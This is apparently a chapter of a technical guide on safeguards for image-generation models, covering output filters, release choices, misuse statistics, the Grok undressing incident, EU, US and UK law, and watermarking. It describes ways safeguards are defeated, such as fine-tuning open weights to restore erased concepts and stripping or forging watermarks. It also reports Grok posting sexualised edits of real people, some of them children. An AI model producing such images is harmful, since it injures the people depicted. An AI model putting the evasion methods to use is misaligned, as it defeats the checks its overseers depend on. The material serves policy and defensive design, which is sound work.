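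### Checking the finished picture

An output filter examines the picture itself, so it can catch harm that the prompt didn't reveal. The filter released with the first version of Stable Diffusion converted each picture into CLIP features and compared them with 17 stored vectors. If the similarity to any of them exceeded a threshold, the program returned a black image. Javier Rando and colleagues showed in 2022 that the filter covered sexual content but not violence.

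Newer services use more capable checkers. OpenAI uses a multimodal reasoning model trained on its content policies. It also compares uploads with hashes of known child abuse images and uses a classifier to look for new ones. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses.

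OpenAI published results for a related classifier, which detects realistic pictures of children so that the service can block edits to them. In 2025 it found 97% of the 1,113 such pictures in a test set, but 20% of the pictures it flagged were not realistic pictures of children. OpenAI had set it to treat borderline cases as children.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how prompt and image checks work together. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, then measured which harmful images each check would have caught. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

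| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Share that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Harmful and missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If the two checks failed independently in standard mode, about 20 of the 685 harmful pictures (2.9%) would get past both. Instead, 27 did, so some pictures were hard for both checks. In thinking mode, the checks missed a larger share of the harmful pictures, but the model produced fewer of them, often by turning a harmful request into a safe picture. The final rates in the two modes were therefore almost the same.

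For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported that a harmful picture reached the user for 1.09% of such prompts with the larger of its two models and 1.41% with the smaller. The larger model relied on blocking more for some subjects than for others. It produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and blocking stopped another 89.1%. For hate prompts, it produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time, so it relied on blocking much less.

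Pictures can also be harmful because they contain useful instructions. When OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for diagrams about making biological toxins, an expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI now checks every input and output for this risk.

Outside tests can give very different figures. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results on 52% of the T2ISafety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 40%. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to make the pictures safer, while Seedream tended to block requests or, when its filters failed, return highly toxic or disturbing pictures. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the prompts and the definition of "safe" differ.

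### How to judge a blocking claim

A developer's claim to block 99% of harmful pictures depends first on which inputs were tested. Direct prompts are the easiest to block, so a thorough test also covers paraphrases, other languages, uploaded pictures and inputs chosen to defeat the safeguard. Results can change with the test set even for the same product. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in the test reported in its own system card, but 1.64% in the newer test that OpenAI used for Images 2.5.

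The next check is whether the weights are open. If they are, users can skip every safeguard except changes to the weights. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few samples can revive an erased concept. A claim that an open model blocks harmful images therefore needs a fine-tuning test, with the number of images and training steps stated.

The developer should also report any damage to the model's ability to draw other things. An average over unrelated prompts can hide damage to subjects closely related to the blocked one, such as other dog breeds, or to things with a similar shape. Li and colleagues check whether a model that can no longer draw guns can still draw cameras. Kil and colleagues found that yes-or-no safety classifiers often accept meaningless noise as safe, so a broken model can get an excellent score. They instead sort pictures into four groups: safe, partly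 harmful, fully harmful and irrelevant to the prompt.

The last figure to look for is the false-refusal rate, measured separately on ordinary requests and on borderline but permitted ones, such as medical drawings or classical nudes. It matters because a service could avoid showing harmful pictures simply by refusing every request. OpenAI gave false-refusal rates in its 2025 card but not in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate requests the newer filters block.

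## Deciding how to release the model, given how such models are misused

Most of the safeguards in the previous section work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. How the developer releases the model therefore determines which safeguards last, and publishing the weights cannot be undone.

### What the developer can still do after release

| | Hosted service | Open weights |
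|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can check every prompt and picture | The developer sees neither |
| Correction | A new filter applies to all users at once | A new version helps only if people switch to it |
| Stopping a misuser | Close the account | Enforce the licence, or ask hosting sites to remove files |
| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Remove the official download, while existing copies keep working |
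| Outside study | Prompts and pictures, unless the developer offers more | Weights, internal signals and retraining |

Licensing the weights to selected companies falls between the two. The developer knows who has a copy and can set terms, but normally can't see what the licensees generate.

Withdrawing a released model achieves little, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. Runway, which had released it, deleted the model's download page in August 2024, but other people uploaded their copies. Some months later, the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on a single site, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

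Creţu and colleagues, who tested the filtering of children from training data, express the goal of a safeguard as a minimum time:

t_adapt + t_try · n ≥ t_max

Here t_adapt is the time needed to modify the model, t_try is the time to make and check one picture, and n is the number of attempts needed to make success likely. The developer chooses t_max, for example 20 years.

Users of a hosted model usually can't modify it, so t_adapt is zero and n has to be very large. At ten seconds per attempt, 20 years is about 63 million attempts. In practice, no filter needs to be that good, because the company can close an account long before then. With open weights, a user can fine-tune the model first, which takes less than an hour on a small graphics card. A safeguard for open weights would have to make fine-tuning take almost as long as training from scratch, and none of the safeguards in the previous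 two sections comes close to that.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service gives up part of this advantage, because it has to check customers' training pictures as well as their prompts.

### The argument over open weights

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that open models stop a few companies from controlling AI and let organisations run it on their own machines. A hospital, for example, can generate or edit scans without sending patient data to anyone. Small companies can fine-tune an existing image model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one.

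The research argument for releasing weights is especially strong for diffusion models, because almost everything outsiders know about copying and concept erasure comes from models whose weights they could download. With a hosted model, they mostly depend on the developer's own figures, and the developer can stop publishing them, as OpenAI did with false-refusal rates.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, however, argued in 2023 that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers can get many of the same benefits by giving researchers and auditors special access. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, wants the law to require safety by design. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), it published a poll in which 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored"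 AI systems are safe by design.

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used the term in a 2024 paper on open models. That year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Both were writing about AI models in general. For image models, the old versions of Stable Diffusion will remain available whatever anyone does, so withholding a new model prevents only the harm its better quality or easier use would add. The next study suggests this added harm can be large.

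Developers of protein-design models also have to decide how to release them. Laboratories use these models to look for medicines and vaccines, but the same abilities could in principle help someone design a harmful protein. The weights of one such model, RFdiffusion, are open. A design has no effect until someone makes the molecule, so misuse can also be controlled at that stage. In 2024 more than 90 protein researchers pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

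### Models made to depict a real person

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied fine-tuned models that people had shared online. They relied on the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and generated no pictures.

Researchers counted 34,439 models on one popular model-sharing site that their creators had tagged "celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that let a model depict a new subject. The tag covered more than famous people. Over 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

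The study's best-known figure, that 96% of such models depict women, comes from a separate sample. The researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 from two sites by hand, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, 2,008 of them women:

| Original model | Variants examined | Depicting a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7% |
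| FLUX.1 | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

Uploads of "celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. By December, 44% of the new FLUX.1 adapters on the main site depicted real people. The timing is some evidence that a better open model can add more than a little risk even when older ones are already available, though it doesn't prove that FLUX.1 caused the increase.

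The numbers don't measure how many pictures people made, or how many of those were sexual. About 14.5% of the "celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and hardly any had an explicit one. Creators had a reason to be discreet, since the site banned suggestive pictures of real people, though it did not clearly ban the models that could make them. The study also missed anything people shared privately.

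Hosting sites can enforce a rule when their operators choose to. The same site prohibited realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models made to produce them. A single user had uploaded 975 of the "celebrity" models, so closing a few accounts could have removed many of them. The site banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of them to another mainstream site.

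### Counting child abuse images

The two main sources of figures count different things. IWF analysts assess individual images and videos against UK law. They find this material through their own searches and public reports, so the totals partly reflect where the analysts look.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, up from about 7,000 in 2024. The total rose by only 14%, but videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images fell by about a third. Several video models with open weights came out in 2025, and IWF thinks they may have contributed to the shift to video.

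*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 count was unusually low, but the six-month count was also about 90% of the total for 2024. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse images the charity deals with. But some of it depicts real children, because people can fine-tune a model on photographs of an earlier victim or on ordinary photographs of a child they know.

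In the first half of 2026, UK children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most CyberTipline reports come from technology companies, and one report may concern many files or none.

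The last figure is misleading. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has one box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons. Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images. It said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that many of the matches were false because it had set its scanner loosely.

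NCMEC sorts the other reports from 2025 as follows:

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Using AI on an existing abuse file, with no written prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to say more | over 133,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
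| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |

These add up to at least 330,000, fewer than the roughly 400,000 that remain after subtracting Amazon's reports. Even 330,000 is about five times the total for 2024, although nobody has broken down the 2024 reports in the same way.

NCMEC's staff also label individual files. Between 2023 and 2025 they identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had marked only about 11,000. A developer who runs a hosted service can help by stating in each report whether the file came from a user, a model or a training set.

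### Fraud and political deception

The evidence on fraud and politics is thinner. Nahema Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected about 200 cases of generative AI misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Attempts to influence public opinion made up 27% of them, and scams and fraud 18%. A count like this overrepresents striking cases. Someone who loses a small sum to a seller with a fake product photograph rarely gets into the news and may never find out that the picture was fake.

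In the best-known fraud, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary. We can't tell from such cases how much diffusion models in particular contribute, because the reports rarely identify the generator and many of the fakes are only sound or text.

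### The Grok incident

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. They asked it to undress women, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the original photograph.

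The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated the number of images:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
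| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children |

The Center's estimate is a simple extrapolation from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised and that Grok made 4.6 million images in the period, so each sampled image represents 230. Sampling error matters little for the total number of sexualised images, but the figure for children is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives that figure a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

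Neither estimate is a count of illegal images. The Center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear and did not assess whether they had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

X first put the responsibility on users, with its safety account warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January the company limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it added technical barriers to undressing real people in images and blocked such edits where they were illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June,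 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general began an investigation, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October.

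The generator was probably not a diffusion model, since xAI described its Aurora image generator as autoregressive when it introduced it in December 2024. It is less clear whether the editing feature still used Aurora a year later. The harm and the remedies would have been the same with either kind of model.

The incident shows that hosted models can be misused too. The company could see every request and change the system at any time, and the January restrictions show that it had the means to act. But it had released the feature without adequate safeguards, on a network where each picture immediately had an audience.

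### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. It applies to realistic pictures, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation itself, so permission to take or publish a photograph is not enough. A parallel clause prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

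The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), developers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, for example safe prompt design and abuse detection. A hosted service can provide both, but it is uncertain what would be adequate for an open model, because someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

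The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so an open licence doesn't avoid the ban. But the ban applies to complete AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. It clearly covers a company that builds an undressing app from downloaded weights, but it is less clear how it applies to a developer who publishes only the weights. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A developer planning an open release in Europe should read the final version first.

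There is little evidence on compliance so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, checked the ten most popular undressing sites on the afternoon the ban took effect and found nine still online. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The one that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law, while a national regulator is less able to act against a site based outside the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, but the result suggests that the sites' operators did not feel obliged to prepare for it.

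National authorities are the main enforcers. The Commission has also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of these tools. These companies are easier to reach than the sites, because they control app stores and advertising.

### US and UK law

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". For forgeries, the maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three years if the person is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

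The Act places no duty on a developer who only trains or releases a model. A developer who adds a public gallery or a social feed may become a platform under the Act and will then need a removal process. Separate US laws already prohibit realistic child abuse images, including generated ones.

UK law covers the tools as well as the images. In February 2025 the government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. By October 2026 adapting or distributing such models was illegal, with sentences of up to five years, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The offence concerns models made or adapted for this purpose, so releasing a general image model is not a crime just because someone could misuse it. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a sexual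 image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody publishes it.

Developers have not been able to test directly whether a model can produce abuse images, because making such an image is a crime. The UK government has announced that it will allow designated organisations to test models this way. IWF welcomes the plan but points out that companies have no legal duty to test before release or to share their results.

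Platforms also have duties. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Releasing in stages

A developer who is unsure of the risks can widen access gradually, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2 in 2022. It admitted a small group in April, began inviting larger numbers of people from a waiting list in July, and opened the service to everyone in September. It blocked edits to realistic faces at first and allowed them that September, after improving its filters.

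Each stage should be large enough to reveal the problems that matter at the next. Suppose a trial produces a million pictures and the developer finds no sexual images of real people among them. By the rule used earlier for copies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million. At 4 billion pictures a week, the volume that OpenAI reports, that rate would produce about 12,000 such images a week. Early users may also behave better than later ones, particularly if they had to apply for access, so the developer should pay testers to try to break the rules.

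Publishing the weights comes last in this sequence. Before then, the developer can fine-tune the model on harmless stand-ins for the banned material and measure how quickly the safeguards fail. Comparing the model with existing open models also makes sense. If it is no better at depicting real people, or if it generates only something narrow such as microscope pictures, releasing it adds little risk of the kinds described here. If it draws convincing likenesses and nudity better than any existing open model, the evidence favours a hosted service, with deeper access for independent researchers, at least until someone finds a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

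## Marking generated content so that it can be recognised

Once a picture leaves the service that made it, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply, and anyone who sees it needs a way to tell that a model made it. The developer can hide a watermark in the picture or attach a signed record to the file. Without either, people depend on detectors that look for traces of the generator.

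### Marks in the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the mark in the noise from which the sampler starts. The operator computes the noise's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves, and replaces the values for the coarsest waves with a secret pattern of concentric rings. Sampling then runs as usual. To check a picture, the operator runs the sampler backwards to recover the starting noise and compares its Fourier transform with the rings. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, but this leaves the rings unchanged.

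The check gives a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the rings this closely by chance. The rings are not quite ordinary noise, so they slightly reduce image quality. With Stable Diffusion 2, FID rose from 25.29 to 25.93.

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this cost by storing bits in the signs of the noise values. Positive means 1 and negative means 0, while the size of each value stays random. A cipher first scrambles the bits so that they look random, which makes the marked noise indistinguishable in practice from ordinary noise. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 values, enough for 64 copies of a 256-bit message. The detector inverts the picture to estimate the original noise, unscrambles the signs and takes a majority vote on each bit.

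Since only the sign matters, the inversion can be approximate. In the earlier worked example, inversion returned 0.299 instead of 0.5, which still has the right sign. Even if each of the 64 copies of a bit independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000.

A user's pictures can still be less varied if the operator reuses the same scrambling, because they all start from the same pattern of signs. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) also hides a 32-bit seed in the noise, so the scrambling can change from picture to picture.

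Inversion needs the model's weights, so if a model is closed, others can't read these marks unless the operator offers a checking service. Both methods need a deterministic sampler. They can also work with flow models. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (2025) reads Tree-Ring marks by running the flow equation backwards.

### A mark in the decoder's weights

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained the latent decoder to embed the mark in the pictures it produces. They first trained an extractor, a network that reads 48 bits from a picture even after cropping or compression. They then fine-tuned the decoder with two losses. One penalised bits the extractor read wrongly, and the other penalised visible differences from the original decoder's picture. The fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics card.

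The new decoder marks every picture without extra computation during sampling, and FID hardly changed. The decoder learned to hide the mark in textured areas, where people don't notice it, so plain pictures are harder to mark. Anyone with the extractor can read the mark, but they can also remove or forge it more easily, so the developer has to keep the extractor private.

### A mark added to the finished picture

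Google's SynthID adds its mark to the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks trained together. One makes small changes to the pixels, and the other has to detect those changes after the picture has been randomly edited. A limit on visible change keeps the mark from being too obvious.

This approach lets Google use one detector for all its generators, including any that don't use diffusion. Checking a picture also takes much less computation than inverting it, which matters if websites check everything people upload. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID-O, the version offered to partners, also stores 136 bits, which can identify the model or customer.

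Changing a picture's pixels to mark it can leave visible defects, so Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for defects in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without the mark. SynthID-O added the fewest visible defects of the eight methods they compared. Two other methods did well on automatic quality measures but badly with human raters, so a builder shouldn't rely on those measures alone.

Google controls who can use the detector. In October 2025 only selected testers had access, but in November Google let the public check pictures through its Gemini app.

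### How many matching bits are enough

An extractor returns 48 bits for any picture, marked or not. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips, about 24 of them will match the developer's signature by chance. The probability of at least m matches is

P(at least m) = [ C(48, m) + C(48, m+1) + … + C(48, 48) ] / 2^48

where C(48, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the 48 bits. For m = 41 the sum is 87,825,941, and 2^48 is about 281 trillion. The probability is therefore 3.1 in 10 million, or 312 false alarms per billion unmarked pictures.

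A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more marks. Fernandez and colleagues found that the extractor read 95% of bits correctly after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 88% after JPEG compression at quality 50. If errors in different bits are independent, these rates give:

| Matching bits required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Marks found after cropping | Marks found after compression |
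|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 30,848 | over 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 41 | 312 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 44 | 0.76 | 91% | 30% |

Real errors cluster in pictures that are hard to mark. At a rate of one false alarm per billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 84% of the cropped pictures, somewhat fewer than the 91% in the table.

Tracing a picture to a user requires a stricter threshold, because comparing it with 1,000 users' signatures makes a false match about 1,000 times as likely as comparing it with one. To keep the overall chance of a false match below one in a million, the threshold has to rise from 41 to 44.

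The false-alarm calculation fails if the bits extracted from unmarked pictures don't behave like coin flips. In the first version of the extractor, one bit came out as 1 for about 95% of unmarked pictures. After correcting this, Fernandez and colleagues checked 1.4 million real photographs against ten signatures, and the false-alarm rate closely matched the formula. Gowal and colleagues set their threshold using a separate collection of marked and unmarked pictures instead of such a formula.

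### Compression, cropping and re-generation

Yang and colleagues compared several marks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with thresholds meant to allow one false alarm per million pictures. They averaged the results over nine kinds of edit, including heavy compression, cropping, blur and noise:

| Mark | Found in unedited pictures | Found after edits | FID (25.23 without a mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct, used in the first Stable Diffusion | 86.6% | 17.3% | 24.97 |
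| Stable Signature | 100% | 49.6% | 25.45 |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 90.6% | 25.43 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.6% | 25.20 |

The choice of edits in a test favours some methods. Gowal and colleagues point out that Yang's group left out rotations and flips, which anyone can make on a phone. In Wen and colleagues' tests, which included a 75-degree rotation, the ring version of Tree-Ring found only 69% of marks on average, even with the limit on false alarms loosened to one per hundred. Heavy JPEG compression barely affected it, and a marked picture still scored higher than an unmarked one 99.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% after cropping and 93.5% after rotation.

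In Google's tests, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marks across 30 everyday edits and 99.72% when each edit was at its strongest. The next best method detected 90.6% and 83.4%. The tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or a million false alarms per billion unmarked pictures, so these percentages are not comparable with those in the table.

Re-generation, which passes a picture through another generative or compression network, is harder for a watermark to survive. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for watermarks, cites two studies in which re-generation removed some marks effectively. When Fernandez and colleagues used general-purpose compression networks, they had to distort pictures by about 13 brightness levels out of 255 before the extractor's results were close to random guessing. Someone who knew more about the generator could remove the mark with less damage to the picture.

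Determined attackers have removed or forged the marks of several published schemes. A forged mark can make a real photograph look generated, or make an innocent user seem responsible for a harmful picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian Shading is vulnerable to forgery, especially if the model's weights leak. As a defence, Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking whether the picture matches a stored fingerprint of something the service generated.

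### When users hold the weights

The program around the model adds any marks in the starting noise or the finished picture, so someone who runs the model can leave them out. In the first Stable Diffusion, they could do this by disabling one line of code.

A mark in the decoder stays unless the user changes or replaces the decoder. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning in 2023, the pictures developed visible defects. But in 2024, Yuepeng Hu and colleagues removed it by fine-tuning while keeping the pictures' quality. So when a model's weights are open, a decoder mark identifies pictures from people who haven't tried to remove it.

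A developer can also try to recognise the model itself. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using prompts that give nearly the same picture from any starting noise. The developer records such prompts before release, then tries them on a suspected copy of the model. The method still worked after fine-tuning and needs no added mark, but it doesn't help someone who has only a picture. Giving nearly the same picture each time is a warning sign of memorisation, so a developer who prevents the model from copying its training images may have fewer such prompts to use.

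### Whether any watermark can resist every attack

A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without clearly harming quality. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them lead to an output that no longer depends on the starting point.

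The attacker keeps changing the output and rejects any change that lowers its quality. Eventually the result is like a random draw from all the good answers. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of those answers, so the result is very unlikely to carry the mark. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermark the developer used.

The theorem requires the final output to match the original in quality, but not in content. Someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood can accept one that shows a different street, while someone who wants to keep a particular picture has less freedom. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed marks made by three text schemes and two image schemes, including Stable Signature, with only minor loss of quality.

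Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, argue that both assumptions fail in practice. They tested three text watermarks. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could still tell in every test which of two original texts an altered text came from. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% when people excluded texts that had become worse.

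The removal rates are the more direct evidence, since a text can lose its watermark and still resemble the original. They show that this attack was unreliable on text in 2025, but the theorem still holds wherever its assumptions are met. This unreliability may not carry over to pictures, because an image generator can change every pixel while keeping the subject. Better models should also make both assumptions easier to meet.

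A weak watermark, which resists only a stated list of edits, can still label pictures from people who aren't trying to hide where the pictures came from, and help developers keep generated pictures out of training data.

### Signed metadata

Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, store a picture's history in the file. The generator writes a record of which tool made the picture and when, computes a hash of the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with free software. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches.

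A signed record doesn't change the image's pixels, and accidental false alarms are practically impossible. Cameras can sign photographs too, which lets honest photographers support their claims. But the signature only proves who signed the record, so a dishonest signer can still write a false one.

The main weakness of a signed record is that it is easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident, and that anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot doesn't carry the record, so a missing record is no evidence that a picture is real. Someone running a model with open weights can also choose not to sign its images. The developer of a hosted service can combine the signed record with a watermark that contains an identifier, so that a checker can look up the record after the file has lost it.

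### Detecting pictures that carry no mark

Detectors that need no mark look for statistical traces of the generator. They can check pictures from any source, but they make far more mistakes than detectors that read a mark. Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2022 detector that found half of the generated pictures while wrongly flagging about 1% of real ones. On a billion real pictures, that would be about 10 million false alarms, compared with 312 for the 48-bit mark.

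Detectors have particular trouble with pictures from new generators. The detector described earlier, for example, missed most of SDXL's pictures. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The image detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank fakes above real pictures, was 45% lower than on older test sets.

People do little better than guessing when they try to tell generated pictures from real ones. In a 2025 Microsoft study by Thomas Roca and colleagues, about 12,500 people judged pictures in an online quiz and were right 62% of the time. Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time. Even with a detector that accurate, many of the flagged pictures can be real when generated ones are uncommon. If one picture in ten is generated and the detector is right 95% of the time on both real and generated pictures,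 only 68% of the pictures it flags are generated.

Training helps people somewhat. Katie Gray and colleagues reported in 2025 that people with ordinary face-recognition skills correctly identified about 31% of generated faces as fake, and 51% after five minutes of training. The faces came from an adversarial network, so the figures may differ for diffusion models. None of these 2025 studies covers the image generators of late 2026, so a builder who plans to rely on a detector should first test it on images from those generators.

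### Marking duties in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate images, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. Labelling a picture does not exempt it from the EU's separate ban on non-consensual sexual imagery.

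The final code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and sets out practical steps for meeting these duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Under the first draft, from December 2025, providers were asked to combine several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique was sufficient.

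The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50. Fines for breaching it can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extra time to comply for systems already on the market before August 2026. A provider of an older system should check the deadline in the adopted amendment.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators of images, video and sound with more than a million monthly users. An amendment passed in 2025 moved its start date to 2 August 2026. Providers must:

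- offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file;
- give users the option of a visible label;
- include a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual file.

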